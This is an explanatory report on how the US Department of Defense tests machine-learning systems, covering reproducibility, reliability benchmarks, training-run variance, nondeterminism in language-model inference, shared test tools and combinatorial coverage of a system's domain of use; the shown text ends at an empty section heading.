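# Reproducibility and reliability benchmarks for military machine-learning systems

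## How armed forces test systems, and what a trained model changes

Test and evaluation means running a system to gather evidence and using it to judge whether the system does its job. Armed forces do this for nearly everything complicated they buy, from radios to missile defences. Machine learning has added a new kind of component to such systems, a program that learns its behaviour from examples, unlike older software, which follows rules an engineer wrote. Test practices developed for aircraft, artillery and ordinary software suit this component badly in several respects.

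In 2019 the Defense Innovation Board, a committee of outside advisers to the US Department of Defense, asked the Department for research on reproducibility, reliability benchmarks, and stronger test and evaluation of AI generally. Reproducibility is whether another team can obtain a consistent result from the same data, code and procedure. Reliability, in engineering, is the probability that a system performs its function without failure over a stated use and under stated conditions. A benchmark is a fixed task, data set and scoring rule for comparing systems.

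### Who does the testing

The US military divides testing into two kinds. Developmental testing takes place while engineers are still designing and building the system, to find faults and check that it meets requirements. In operational testing, typical users operate the system under realistic conditions to judge whether it works in its mission. A surveillance camera could meet every requirement for sharpness and range but still fail operational testing because its crew cannot read the display in sunlight.

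Government test teams plan and run developmental tests for the programmes they are attached to. The office of Developmental Test, Evaluation, and Assessments guides these teams and reports to the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering. The Under Secretary approves the developmental test strategy for one class of major programmes. For the other programmes under oversight, the Under Secretary gives an independent analysis to the official who decides whether the programme proceeds to the next stage.

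Agencies inside the services run operational tests. According to GAO, the audit office of Congress, they include the Army Test and Evaluation Command, the Navy's Operational Test and Evaluation Force and the Air Force's operational test centre. The office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation sits above these agencies. It reviews their plans for programmes on an oversight list and reports to Congress. According to MeriTalk's *DoD Downsizing Operational Test and Evaluation Office*, Congress created the office in 1983 to advise the defence secretary on operational testing and on live-fire testing, which examines how well a system survives attack and how lethal it is. The president nominates the director, and the Senate confirms the nominee.

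That office is much smaller than it was. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the change in a memo of May 27, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), and GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) reviews the results. According to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), the memo cut authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30; staffing had recovered to 45 by September 2025. The office has also taken its annual reports off its public website, and readers now need a Department access card to open them, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026).

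The Department also has an office for AI, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which issues guidance and methods for testing AI and works on common test tools with the developmental and operational offices. The Department formed it by merging the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, its first central body for AI, with the Defense Digital Service, the Chief Data Officer and a data-analytics programme called Advana. The four had begun working together in 2021, according to the CDAO's published history. Until August 2025 the CDAO's head reported directly to the Deputy Secretary of Defense. A memo of August 14 that year placed the office under research and engineering, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025), so it now answers to the same Under Secretary as the developmental test office. In February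 2026, only 3 of its 10 authorised posts for responsible AI were filled, according to a GAO finding reported in Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026).

An executive order of September 5, 2025 allows the Department of Defense to use "Department of War" as a second name. The main documents on AI testing predate the order and have the older name.

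### One binding manual and one guidebook

Two of those documents matter most, and they differ in how binding they are. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), issued by the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, took effect on December 9, 2024, and binds every part of the Department of Defense, including the military services. Programme managers and test agencies "must" follow its requirements for operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. In this usage, an AI-enabled system is the whole system, including its sensors, software and operators, and the AI model is the trained component inside it.

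The other document is the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook*, which the developmental test office published in February 2025. It offers government test teams advice that programmes are not required to follow, whereas the manual is binding on test agencies. The same office states on its web page, *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, that it has no formally approved policy on the subject yet and refers readers to the guidebook in the meantime.

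The manual, however, focuses on supervised learning, in which developers train a model on examples with known right answers. It expressly excludes reinforcement learning (training by reward for success at a task) and generative AI (models that produce text, images or code) until procedures for them are more mature. The exclusion of generative AI has become a large gap. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) reported in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that US Central Command had used Claude, Anthropic's language model, through Palantir's Maven Smart System during Operation Epic Fury.

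The director can approve exceptions to the manual for programmes on the oversight list. In January 2026, Hegseth also announced a "barrier removal" team inside research and engineering with authority to waive requirements not set by statute, according to the Department of War's *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. He named test and evaluation among the barriers. Statute requires operational and live-fire testing of weapons, but the manual's AI-specific steps are the Department's own rules, so they look more exposed to a waiver.

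### Training a model and scoring it

Suppose an air force wants software that finds vehicles in aerial photographs. Writing rules by hand about edges, wheels and shadows would probably be too difficult. With machine learning, developers instead collect many photographs that people have labelled "vehicle" or "no vehicle". They train a model by running each photograph through it, comparing the output with the label, and using the error to adjust the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine what output a given input produces.

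A computer-vision model may have hundreds of millions of parameters, and a large language model billions. The Department of Defense notes in the guidebook that the mathematics resembles ordinary statistical regression. However, an analyst can say what each coefficient means in a regression of fuel use on speed and weight, but generally can't interpret a vision model's parameters this way.

Testers score a detector by running it on labelled images and counting four outcomes. The table, called a confusion matrix, gives invented results for 1,000 image tiles, 100 of which contain a vehicle.

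| | Output: vehicle | Output: no vehicle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vehicle present | 80 (true positives) | 20 (false negatives) |
| No vehicle present | 40 (false positives) | 860 (true negatives) |

Accuracy, the share of all outputs that are right, is (80 + 860) / 1,000, or 94%. Precision, the share of "vehicle" outputs that are right, is 80 / (80 + 40), or about 67%. Recall, the share of real vehicles that the detector finds, is 80 / (80 + 20), or 80%.

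A detector can score well on one of the three measures and badly on another. One that always outputs "no vehicle" would have 90% accuracy on these tiles but zero recall. Most detectors produce a graded score, and developers choose the threshold above which a detection counts as a vehicle. Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the number of false positives. Suppose the detector now finds 90 of the 100 vehicles but also produces 110 false positives. Accuracy drops to 88% and precision to 45%. A commander searching for missile launchers might still prefer this version if an analyst checks each detection, but it would be alarming if the detections went straight to a weapon.

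Scores also depend on the mix of test images. Suppose the original detector is used in a region where only 10 tiles in 1,000 contain a vehicle, and it performs exactly as well as before on each kind of tile. It finds 8 of the 10 vehicles and raises about 44 false alarms. Precision falls from 67% to about 15%, while accuracy rises slightly, to about 95%. A commander therefore learns rather little from a score without a description of the test images.

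The manual requires a programme's test strategy to include metrics such as these three and to explain how the programme will derive others for its own mission. It sets no passing mark for any of them. The Department of Defense's guidebook advises checking that the chosen metric reflects what users value, and warns that the wrong metric can do more harm than none. For the same reason, it cautions about single scores that blend precision and recall as though the two always mattered equally.

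### Why older test methods strain

Testers of physical systems rely on a performance envelope, the range of conditions within which a system works. An aircraft's envelope might cover altitudes, cruising speeds and weather. Behaviour inside the envelope mostly changes smoothly and slowly, so a team can measure it at a modest number of well-chosen points and estimate the behaviour between them. Engineers also tend to know where behaviour stops changing smoothly. For example, aircraft behave oddly near the speed of sound, and a two-way voice link becomes hard to use as the delay approaches 200 milliseconds.

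The guidebook lists five features of machine learning that undermine this way of working: unpredictable outputs, sensitivity to small changes in input, opacity, many dimensions, and dependence on training data.

Two properties of trained models cause most of the difficulty in testing. Their errors often follow no neat statistical distribution, and extreme outliers are not unusual. A very small change in an image can also flip the output. Failures may therefore occur throughout the range of conditions, not only at its edges, where a tester would expect them, and no physical theory predicts where they will be. Good results at two neighbouring test points no longer guarantee a good result between them. The Department of Defense concludes that standard experimental designs tend to make such systems look more predictable than they are and miss their worst behaviour. Sensitivity to small changes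 also makes failures harder to reproduce, because two flights over the same road never produce identical pixels and a team may be unable to recreate the exact input on which a model failed.

A trained model's opacity makes its failures hard to diagnose, even after someone has found them. In conventional software, an engineer can usually trace a wrong output to particular lines of code and work out what else those lines affect. Engineers have no equivalent way to trace an error through a model's hundreds of millions of uninterpreted parameters.

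Five test conditions at four settings each make 1,024 combinations, which would take a lot of flying to test but could conceivably be run in simulation. A greyscale image only 100 pixels square has 10,000 dimensions, one for each pixel value that can vary, so no test programme will cover more than a tiny fraction of the possible images.

What a trained model can do depends on the examples its developers collected. A detector trained on photographs of desert roads may do poorly over snow, and its code will not show this weakness. Testers therefore have to examine the training data as well as the product, a step rarely needed for mechanical parts such as a gearbox.

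The older test methods regain much of their value when testers can bound how far a model's behaviour strays between tested points. The guidebook mentions formal methods, which are mathematical proofs about a system's behaviour and can in some cases compute a limit on a trained model's worst errors. For other cases, it proposes using ordinary experimental design to estimate average performance and a separate adversarial search, in which each test result guides the choice of the next test, to look for the worst performance. The problem does not affect everything sold as AI. The Department treats programs that follow human-written rules, including many older systems sold under that name, as just software, to which standard software tests apply. All of this is the judgement of a professional community, which the Department describes as a current consensus that it will probably have to revise.

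### What the Board asked for in 2019

The Board made its recommendations after Department leaders asked it to propose ethical principles for military AI. Over 15 months, it took public comments, heard from more than 100 experts, and tested its draft principles in a classified "red team" session and a tabletop exercise. The Defense Innovation Board's *AI Principles* appeared in October 2019. The Board is an independent advisory committee and does not speak for the Department, which could accept or reject any of its recommendations.

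The Board proposed that military AI be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The "reliable" principle covers testing. It says a system should have an "explicit, well-defined domain of use", meaning stated tasks and conditions, and that the Department should test and assure the system's safety, security and robustness within that domain throughout its life. Under this principle, any claim that a system is reliable applies only to a stated use, and a single test before fielding is not enough. The Department adopted a lightly reworded version of the five principles in 2020.

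Twelve recommendations follow the principles, and three of them concern testing.

In Recommendation 6, the Board asked the research and engineering office to invest in research that makes AI systems more reproducible. It observed that AI researchers were themselves struggling with this and saw a chance for the Department to contribute. It also expected the work to help with the "black box" problem, which is that people can't understand how a system reaches its conclusions. That seems optimistic, because a second team can reproduce a result exactly without knowing why the model produced it. Reproducible experiments do make a model easier to study, though, which may be all the Board meant.

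Recommendation 7, headed "Define reliability benchmarks", is a single 21-word sentence. It calls for the same office to "explore how best to craft appropriate benchmarks" for the performance of AI systems, including relative to human performance. Reliability, the term in the heading, is a different quantity from performance. The invented detector's 94% accuracy measures its performance on one set of tiles. Its reliability would be the probability that it gets through a six-hour patrol without a serious miss, which nobody could calculate from the accuracy figure without knowing what the patrol will fly over.

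Comparing systems with people is also difficult for some tasks. The Defense Innovation Board partly acknowledged this in the supporting document to its *AI Principles*, which criticised definitions of AI that use human intelligence as the standard, because some systems do things no person does, such as sonar or electromagnetic sensing. For photographs, a human baseline is easy to imagine, since testers could give trained analysts the same tiles and count their errors. For a radar signal that no analyst could read unaided, the baseline would have to be a person using an older tool, and the result would depend on which tool.

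Recommendation 8 gives the lead to the developmental test office. The Department should use or improve its existing test procedures, build new infrastructure where AI needs it, and follow the software testing guidelines in the Board's earlier study of software acquisition. An appendix to the supporting document covers the Department's existing test capacity and its gaps.

All three are very short. They name offices and aims, but no metric, pass threshold, sum of money or date. An advisory board could reasonably leave such details to the people who would do the work, and a numerical standard for every kind of military AI would probably have been foolish in 2019. But the brevity makes it hard to say whether the Department has complied, because a single workshop could satisfy an instruction to "explore" benchmarks.

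The Department of Defense's later documents suggest that recommendation 7, at least, remains largely open. In its February 2025 guidebook, the Department still wrote that the errors of machine-learning systems would require new reliability metrics. Peck (2026) reported in *Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned* that the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the Department, was seeking an evaluation system in March 2026. The system would test any contractor's model against benchmarks for particular missions and compare people alone, AI alone, and the two as a team. Individual programmes may well have good benchmarks of their own, but the Unit's notice shows that the Department was still looking for a common way to run them more than six years after the Board's request.

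## Whether a test result can be reproduced

Suppose a contractor reports that its vehicle detector scored 90%, and a government team that repeats the test gets 87%. The contractor may have exaggerated, or the gap could come from a different graphics processor, corrected labels, or a retrained model that kept its old name. Until testers can tell these explanations apart, they will learn little from a common benchmark of the kind the Defense Innovation Unit was seeking in 2026. Asking whether a result can be reproduced involves three separate questions.

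| Question | What stays fixed | What can differ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Does the same model give the same output twice? | The trained model and the input | Hardware, software settings, other work on the same computer |
| Does the same training recipe give an equivalent model? | Data, code and procedure | Random numbers, order of the examples, hardware |
| Does another team reach the same finding? | The claim under test | Team, computers, scoring software, sometimes the test data |

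A system can be reproducible in one sense but not in another. A saved model may give identical outputs every time, even though another model trained the same way turns out noticeably worse. A language model may word its answer differently on every run and still get the same average score from every team that tests it.

### Where the variation comes from

At the start of training, the program sets the model's parameters to small random values. It uses more random numbers to shuffle the examples and often to crop or flip images. A computer produces these numbers by a fixed calculation from a starting value called the seed, so an engineer who records the seed can get the same sequence again. Training with a different seed produces a model with different parameters, and the two models can have equal scores but fail on different images.

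The order of the data matters because developers feed in examples in small batches and adjust the parameters after each batch. The version of the data also matters but is easier to overlook. Suppose an analyst corrects 300 wrong labels in a folder of drone images without renaming the folder. A second team then runs the same code with the same command on different data. A cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes when any part of a file changes, would reveal the difference if somebody had recorded it before the corrections.

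Hardware adds variation through rounding. A machine that keeps three significant digits can get two different answers when it adds 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. Working from left to right, it rounds 1.004 down to 1.00 twice and ends with 1.00. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 1.008 and rounds up to 1.01. Graphics processors keep more digits but have the same problem. They split long sums into many parts, and the order in which they combine the parts can depend on the chip, the software library and the number of inputs being processed at once. Training repeats such sums many times, so tiny differences can grow. Common training software has settings that force a fixed order, but they usually slow the computation and generally don't guarantee the same result on another type of chip.

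A model trained on a large server may also be too big for a drone's onboard computer. Engineers then compress it, for example by storing each parameter in 8 bits instead of 32, or convert it to the format another chip needs. The result is technically a different model, and its average score may not reveal the change. Two models that each get 1,800 of 2,000 cases right could disagree on as many as 400 of them. Testers can find these disagreements through differential testing, in which they run both versions on the same inputs and treat each disagreement as a possible fault. DoD Manual 5000.101, the Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), gives differential testing as an example of the up-to-date methods that operational tests should be based on.

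The Department of Defense's guidebook uses the term "practical irreproducibility" for the problem that no two flights yield the same pixels. Recording can ease this problem. If the aircraft stores the exact image on which the detector failed, engineers can replay it through the model repeatedly. However, storage adds weight and uses power. The Defense Innovation Board noted in 2019 that research might be needed on how much data small systems at the front should keep for reviews after a deployment.

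### How far retraining can move a score

Suppose a model gets 90% of 2,000 independent test cases right. Even with the model frozen, another 2,000 cases of the same kind would give a slightly different score. The standard error, the typical size of this sampling error, depends on the share of right answers, p, and the number of cases, n:

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n) = √(0.9 × 0.1 / 2,000) ≈ 0.0067, or 0.67 percentage points

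Multiplying by 1.96 gives the usual 95% range, about plus or minus 1.3 points.

Now suppose that retraining with new seeds changes the model's true accuracy with a standard deviation of 2 points. The two kinds of error are independent, so their squares add:

total standard deviation = √(0.67² + 2²) ≈ 2.11 points

95% range = 1.96 × 2.11 ≈ 4.1 points either way

If the recipe's average accuracy is 90%, a newly trained model would therefore usually score between about 86% and 94% on a fresh set of 2,000 cases. If the team has trained only one model, its 90% may be above or below the recipe's average, so training variation counts twice, once for that model and once for the next. The range for the next model's true accuracy then widens to about 5.7 points either side of 90%.

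More test data would hardly help. With 20,000 cases the sampling error shrinks to plus or minus 0.4 points, but the combined range only falls from 4.1 to 3.9. The team has to train quite a few more models, because five training runs that show a standard deviation of 2 points are compatible with a true standard deviation anywhere from about 1.2 to nearly 6, if the scores follow a normal distribution. Even five runs may be feasible for a small image classifier but not for a large language model.

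If the Department is buying one frozen model, the narrow range is the right one, since the model will not be retrained. A contractor who claims that a training method reaches 90%, or who will retrain the model every few months, should be judged by the wide range.

How much accuracy varies between training runs depends heavily on the test images. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller, Moldovan and colleagues, 2020) reports results for 50 copies of a standard image classifier that differed only in their random seeds. The standard deviation of their accuracy was about 0.1 percentage points on ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs, but about 2.4 points on artificially pixelated versions of such photographs. The paper reports a similar pattern in models that grade eye disease from retinal photographs, whose scores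 varied more on images from a type of camera missing from the training data. It attributes this pattern to underspecification, meaning that many different models fit the training data and pass the usual test equally well but behave differently once conditions change.

This is a problem for military buyers, who will often change the conditions in which a detector is used. Fifty detectors could perform about equally well on the contractor's test set and then perform differently when an aircraft gets a new sensor. Reporting a small spread between training runs is therefore of little use unless the report also gives the spread on images from the conditions in which the detector will work.

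Some of the variation between runs, though, is harmless. Jordan (2024), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets and Distributions*, studied repeated trainings on ImageNet and on a smaller image collection, CIFAR-10. Scores on the fixed test set varied between runs, but the models' underlying accuracy on the population behind that test set hardly varied. Most of the differences in score came from which borderline test images each model happened to get right. If models make their errors independently, the standard deviation of scores on 2,000 cases at 90% accuracy cannot exceed the 0.67 points calculated above. A spread of 2 points would therefore be a sign that some of the models really are better than others.

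The distinction matters because the Department's manual allows model testing to include repeating the training until the model reaches its required metrics. Suppose the requirement is 92% and the recipe in the example averages 90%. About one run in six would pass, so a developer who keeps trying has a better than even chance of success within four runs. If the true accuracies differ by 2 points, the passing model is probably better than those from the other runs. If the runs differ only by luck on those particular test images, most of the gain will disappear on new ones. To find out which is the case, testers can score the chosen model on cases that played no part in the choice, and they should also ask how many runs came before it.

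### Language models give different answers to the same prompt

Language models generate text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for choosing the next. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At a temperature of zero, the program always picks the highest-scoring token, so the same prompt should in principle always produce the same text.

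Language models often give different responses to the same prompt, even at a temperature of zero, which should in theory make the output repeatable. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He of the AI company Thinking Machines Lab asked an open model with 235 billion parameters to describe the physicist Richard Feynman. He sent the same prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different responses. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, but at the next token 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens and 8 as New York City.

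Horace He traced the differences to rounding. Computers that serve language models process several requests together, and the size of the group changes the order in which the chip adds numbers, which can change how the results are rounded. A user's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service. When He rewrote the relevant operations so that group size no longer affected the order, all 1,000 texts came out identical. The fix made the system slower. In a speed test on a smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42.

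Some differences in wording, such as two names for the same birthplace, do not affect a test score, but small differences can change the score when a model reasons at length before it answers. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Yuan, Li, Ding and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size, always choosing the highest-scoring token. For one 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, accuracy varied by up to 9 percentage points between combinations, and response length by up to 9,000 tokens. Calculating with more digits removed most of the variation but needed more memory or time.

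If two contractors' models differ by 5 points on a benchmark, testers first need to know whether the same computers ran both. They can also repeat each test several times and report the spread of scores, which takes much less computing than retraining the models. Keeping the computing setup the same is harder when a model runs on a provider's service, because the customer doesn't control the chip or how many requests are processed together, and may not learn when either changes. The Department has no binding rule on any of this for language models, since its operational test manual excludes generative AI.

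### What testers must record and what developers must hand over

For the supervised models that the manual covers, the Department of Defense recognises that repeated training runs on the same inputs can produce different models, and says that testers will account for this when they plan, run and analyse tests. The provision is in a list of things that model testing "may include". It doesn't specify a number of training runs or an acceptable spread, so a programme that trains one model and tests it once would probably comply.

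The manual has stricter rules on compression and conversion. Both fall under the compulsory testing of the model inside the whole system, and testers must consider their effects wherever a programme moves a model between platforms. A score from the developer's server is therefore not enough for the version on the drone. The manual again sets no limit on how much accuracy a model may lose.

Test plans must explain when, how and how often developers train their models, including any training during a test event. Interpreted broadly, "how often" would include failed attempts before a model passed. Plans must also use data and model versions to identify how the inputs or outputs of AI components have changed over time. The test organisations, working with the programme manager and contractor, must also track the configuration of the hardware and software used for any simulations. With these records,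 a team can at least establish whether two scores came from the same model.

The programme's test strategy must include data cards and model cards. A data card explains where a dataset came from, how people collected and labelled it, and what it is for. A model card gives a trained model's intended uses, limitations, and measured performance under various conditions. The Defense Innovation Board recommended looking at both kinds of document in 2019, when Microsoft, Google and IBM were piloting them. The board wanted datasheets to cover the assumptions behind the data, the collection period, the cleaning steps, and a suggested retirement date. The Department of Defense now calls cards a best practice in its guidebook and tells test teams to use them to find risks worth testing.

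Cards are useful for deciding what to test, but nobody could rebuild a model from them. The manual's definitions of the two cards don't list random seeds, chip types or versions of software libraries. The developer writes the cards, so anything the developer misunderstands about the data will probably end up in them. A tester who reads "images from four desert ranges" on a card still has to open some of the images to check.

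The manual therefore also directs test organisations to work with the programme manager on contract terms that give them access to the developer's computing environment, training and validation data, model designs, trained parameters, and training settings. The access should be detailed enough for them to evaluate the developer's performance results. With this access, a government team could repeat the scoring, check whether the stored model is the one in the report, and retrain it if the budget allowed. However, the manual directs test organisations only to inform contracts, and a programme may already have signed one without these terms.

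### What the Department has paid for

The Department's most visible investment in this area is the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC), a set of shared software tools. In its August 2022 briefing, *Test & Evaluation of AI Capabilities*, the CDAO described the aim as interoperable software for rigorously testing AI models across many kinds of models and computing environments. According to Bennet's *DoD Office Launches Software Prototype Challenge for AI Test and Evaluation* (2022), the office asked industry for prototypes on November 21 that year. The call concerned object detection and image classification.

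The CDAO's slides *Test and Evaluation of AI Enabled Capabilities* (2024) listed 11 tools in the programme as of February 2024. Five already existed as open-source software, including IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, which attacks a model with deliberately misleading inputs. MORSE Corp supplied three others for routine tasks. One splits data into training and test sets without skewing them towards any group, one looks for wrong labels, and one turns results into PowerPoint reports. A companion platform called RAVEN included a model registry, which stores each trained model with its history. The CDAO expected registries to make it easier to trace a test result to the model that produced it.

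All of this was about testing models on their own, not complete systems. The office explained that tools for models could serve many missions, while later stages of testing needed specialist knowledge of each field.

A separate library, MAITE (Modular AI Trustworthy Engineering), makes the JATIC tools work together. When one group's dataset doesn't fit another group's model, an engineer writes a small adapter, often without documenting it. The next team writes a different one, and such differences can cause a reproduction to fail. MAITE defines the required inputs and outputs for five kinds of component: datasets, loaders that deliver the data in batches, augmentations that alter it, models, and metrics. Software can then check a component against these definitions before anyone runs it.

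The check covers the names and data types of values but not what the values mean. Suppose one dataset describes the box around a vehicle by two opposite corners, and another by its centre, width and height. Both use four numbers, so an automatic check of types could accept either, and a detector scored using the wrong format would appear to perform very badly. Programmers have to read the library's documentation to find out what the values should mean.

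MAITE's developers list reproducibility as one of five design objectives, so that later teams can update or audit a test. They concede in a footnote that no standard yet exists for combining the components into a complete test procedure, so there is no central way to keep records of one. MAITE can therefore help a second team connect the same parts, but that team still depends on the first team's notes for which parts to use, their order and their settings.

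It is debatable whether JATIC responds to the Board. The CDAO's *Pathway to AI Readiness* says JATIC's products address reproducibility, among other things. But in its 2024 slides, the office justified the programme with a survey of what the Department's own AI programmes wanted, without mentioning the Board, and said the purpose was to move existing test work into wider use. JATIC is also mostly engineering, whereas the Board had asked for research. Engineering may well have been the more urgent need, because testers whose tools don't work together will gain little from a new theory of training variation.

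The Army has approached the same problem through procedure. Maffey, Dotterrer and colleagues (2023), from the Army's AI Integration Center, the Army Cyber Institute and Carnegie Mellon University, proposed a framework and software called MLTE (pronounced "melt"). They argued that many organisations want to know whether machine learning will work in production but have no cohesive method for finding out.

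### Reproducibility and the black box

Reproducibility can give only limited help with the "black box" problem, which the Board hoped it would address, because teams can reproduce a result without being able to explain it. Suppose ten teams run a detector on identical computers, using its developer's complete archive of parameters, seeds, data and software. They get identical outputs, and the detector misses every truck under snow, but none of the teams can explain why. If the test set contains no snow, they will also all get the same high score, which is misleading for winter use.

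Elsewhere in its supporting document, the Board discussed a more direct remedy, explainable AI, meaning systems that can show the logic behind a recommendation. It saw this as a possible means of verification and pointed to a research programme at DARPA, the Department's advanced research agency. It thought the level of explanation should depend on what was at stake.

JATIC includes XAITK, a toolkit from the software company Kitware for explaining the output of opaque models. It produces saliency maps, which shade an image to show the areas that most affected the model's output. Kitware's *CDAO JATIC* reports a one-year, $2.2 million award to continue work on XAITK and on NRTK, a second toolkit, which alters images as real sensors and conditions would. Kitware is exploring how to use the two together, so that a map might show what a detector was responding to when haze or blur made it fail.

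The Board's claim is more convincing here. One common way to make a saliency map is to cover a small patch of the image, run the model again, record how much its score changes, and repeat this across the whole image. If the score varies by 0.02 between runs on the unaltered image, an engineer cannot attribute a change of 0.01 to the covered patch. This kind of explanation therefore works only if the model's outputs are repeatable.

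Variation between training runs also means that an explanation of one model's failure may not apply to the next model. D'Amour and colleagues found that models with almost identical scores on the usual test can respond quite differently to altered images, so they may be relying on different features. An engineer who has worked out why a detector misses trucks under snow may have to start again after the detector is retrained.

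## Stating and covering the domain of use

A system's domain of use states the tasks and conditions it is meant to handle and has been tested for. A detector that misses trucks under snow has failed only if its stated domain includes snow. The Department's operational test manual prescribes no format for a domain of use. A usable one for the invented vehicle detector might look like this.

| Element | Entry |
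| --- | --- |
| Task | Mark vehicles in still aerial photographs for an analyst to check |
| Targets | Trucks and armoured vehicles at least 5 metres long |
| Terrain | Desert, farmland and towns, without snow |
| Weather and light | Sunrise to dusk, in clear air, haze or light rain |
| Sensor | One named camera, at 1,000 to 4,000 metres |
| Adversary behaviour | Hiding vehicles under trees or camouflage netting, but no decoys |
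| Users | Analysts who have completed the detector's training course |
| Excluded uses | Sending detections straight to a weapon; following civilian cars |

Each entry must be specific enough to check. A tester can measure whether a vehicle is "at least 5 metres long", but people could disagree after the test about which vehicles count as "large". The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) warns that requirements for autonomous systems are often too broad or too narrow, incomplete, subjective or untestable.

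The domain of use is a decision about where the armed forces may use the system, so it can differ from the training distribution, meaning the kinds of scene in the developer's data and how often each appears. If the developer's archive holds 40,000 desert images and none of farmland, farmland still belongs to the domain in the table, and the tests have to show whether the detector works there. Nor would an archive full of snow scenes from another customer permit the armed forces to use the detector in snow. The Department of Defense allows for such mismatches in its manual, which says that independent test data will include examples unlike the training data.

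Makers of self-driving cars use a related idea, the operational design domain. SAE International, the engineering body whose standard defines the levels of driving automation, uses the term for the conditions in which a driving system is designed to function, such as road type, weather and time of day. The task there is always driving, but a military statement has to name the task, because the same detector could serve an analyst, a supply planner or a missile. Car companies can also keep to easy streets at first, where hardly anyone is trying to make the car fail. Armed forces have much less choice about where they operate. The autonomous-systems guidebook gives the example of a ground vehicle built for well-marked American roads that the military later needs in Britain, where traffic keeps left, or on unmarked roads.

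### From "domain of use" to "uses"

The wording that the Department of Defense adopted in February 2020, as reported in *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics*, differs in a few places from the Defense Innovation Board's text.

| Board, October 2019 | Department, February 2020 |
| --- | --- |
| AI systems "should have" | AI capabilities "will have" |
| an "explicit, well-defined domain of use" | "explicit, well-defined uses" |
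| "safety, security, and robustness" | "safety, security and effectiveness" |
| "tested and assured" | "subject to testing and assurance" |

Dropping "domain" probably matters most for testers. "Finding vehicles in aerial photographs" is arguably an explicit, well-defined use, but it would be a poor description of a domain because it doesn't mention terrain, weather or sensor. Dropping "robustness" has a similar effect. A robust system keeps working when conditions vary or somebody interferes with it. "Effectiveness", in the Department's test vocabulary, is about whether the system accomplishes its mission, so a detector could be effective on a typical day without being robust.

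Few people seem to have worried about this at the time. Navy Times' *The Pentagon now has 5 principles for artificial intelligence* (2020) reports that Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who then ran the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, attributed most of the changes to lawyers and said the final text kept "the spirit and intent" of the Board's. *Defense Department Officially Adopts AI Ethics Principles*, from the trade outlet GovCIO Media, called the two lists "just about identical". The adopted text is firmer in one respect, since "will" allows less discretion than "should". Test agencies also already know how to evaluate effectiveness, and they do so under realistic conditions.

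For supervised models, the 2024 manual has since restored most of what the rewording lost. It requires test organisations to define the operational space and lists robustness against adversarial inputs as a measure of model performance. The looser wording matters more for generative AI, which the manual does not cover.

### Measuring how much of the domain the tests reach

Software engineers usually measure test coverage by counting the lines and decisions in the code that their tests exercise. For the most critical aviation software, they must show that each condition inside a decision can change the result on its own. Kuhn, Raunak and colleagues (2024), in *Measurements to Improve AI/ML Training Data Sets*, point out that this standard doesn't fit neural networks, which most image detectors use. A network puts every image through much the same arithmetic, so a handful of photographs can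 exercise nearly all of its code but reveal little about how it responds to a rare scene.

Testers can instead measure coverage of the inputs. Accidents often involve several conditions at once, and Kuhn and colleagues cite one in which a camera failed to recognise a white truck. White paint is easy to see against dark trees, and most trucks are easy to see against a bright sky, but a white truck may be hard to distinguish from a bright sky. A tester who varies one condition at a time could miss this failure.

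Combinatorial coverage measures how many such combinations a set of tests contains. Testers list the factors that might matter and divide each into a few values, or levels. A t-way combination is a particular choice of values for t of the factors, so "netting at dusk" is a two-way combination, or pair. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) defines the measure as the proportion of valid t-way combinations that appear in a set:

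t-way coverage = distinct t-way combinations in the tests / all valid t-way combinations

"Valid" removes impossible cases, such as heavy rain from a cloudless sky.

Suppose testers of the vehicle detector choose five factors with three levels each: terrain (desert, farmland, town), light (high sun, low sun, dusk), weather (clear, haze, light rain), altitude (low, middle, high) and concealment (none, trees, netting). If every combination is possible, the counts are:

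full combinations = 3⁵ = 243

pairs = 10 ways to choose two factors × 3² = 90

triples = 10 ways to choose three factors × 3³ = 270

A test set that contains 72 of the 90 pairs has a pairwise coverage of 72/90, or 80%.

Each test flight sets all five factors at once, so it covers ten pairs, which keeps the number of tests low. Eight well-chosen flights can cover 72 pairs, and eleven can cover all 90. The reduction in tests grows with the number of factors. Twenty factors at three levels each have about 3.5 billion full combinations but only 1,710 pairs.

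However, eight flights contain at most 80 of the 270 triples (30%) and only 8 of the 243 full combinations (3%). How reassuring it is to cover 80% of pairs depends on how many conditions must coincide for the system to fail. In ordinary software, most known faults are triggered by only a few factors coinciding. There is less reason to expect this of a trained model, because a tiny change to the image can flip its output.

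### What an 80% figure can hide

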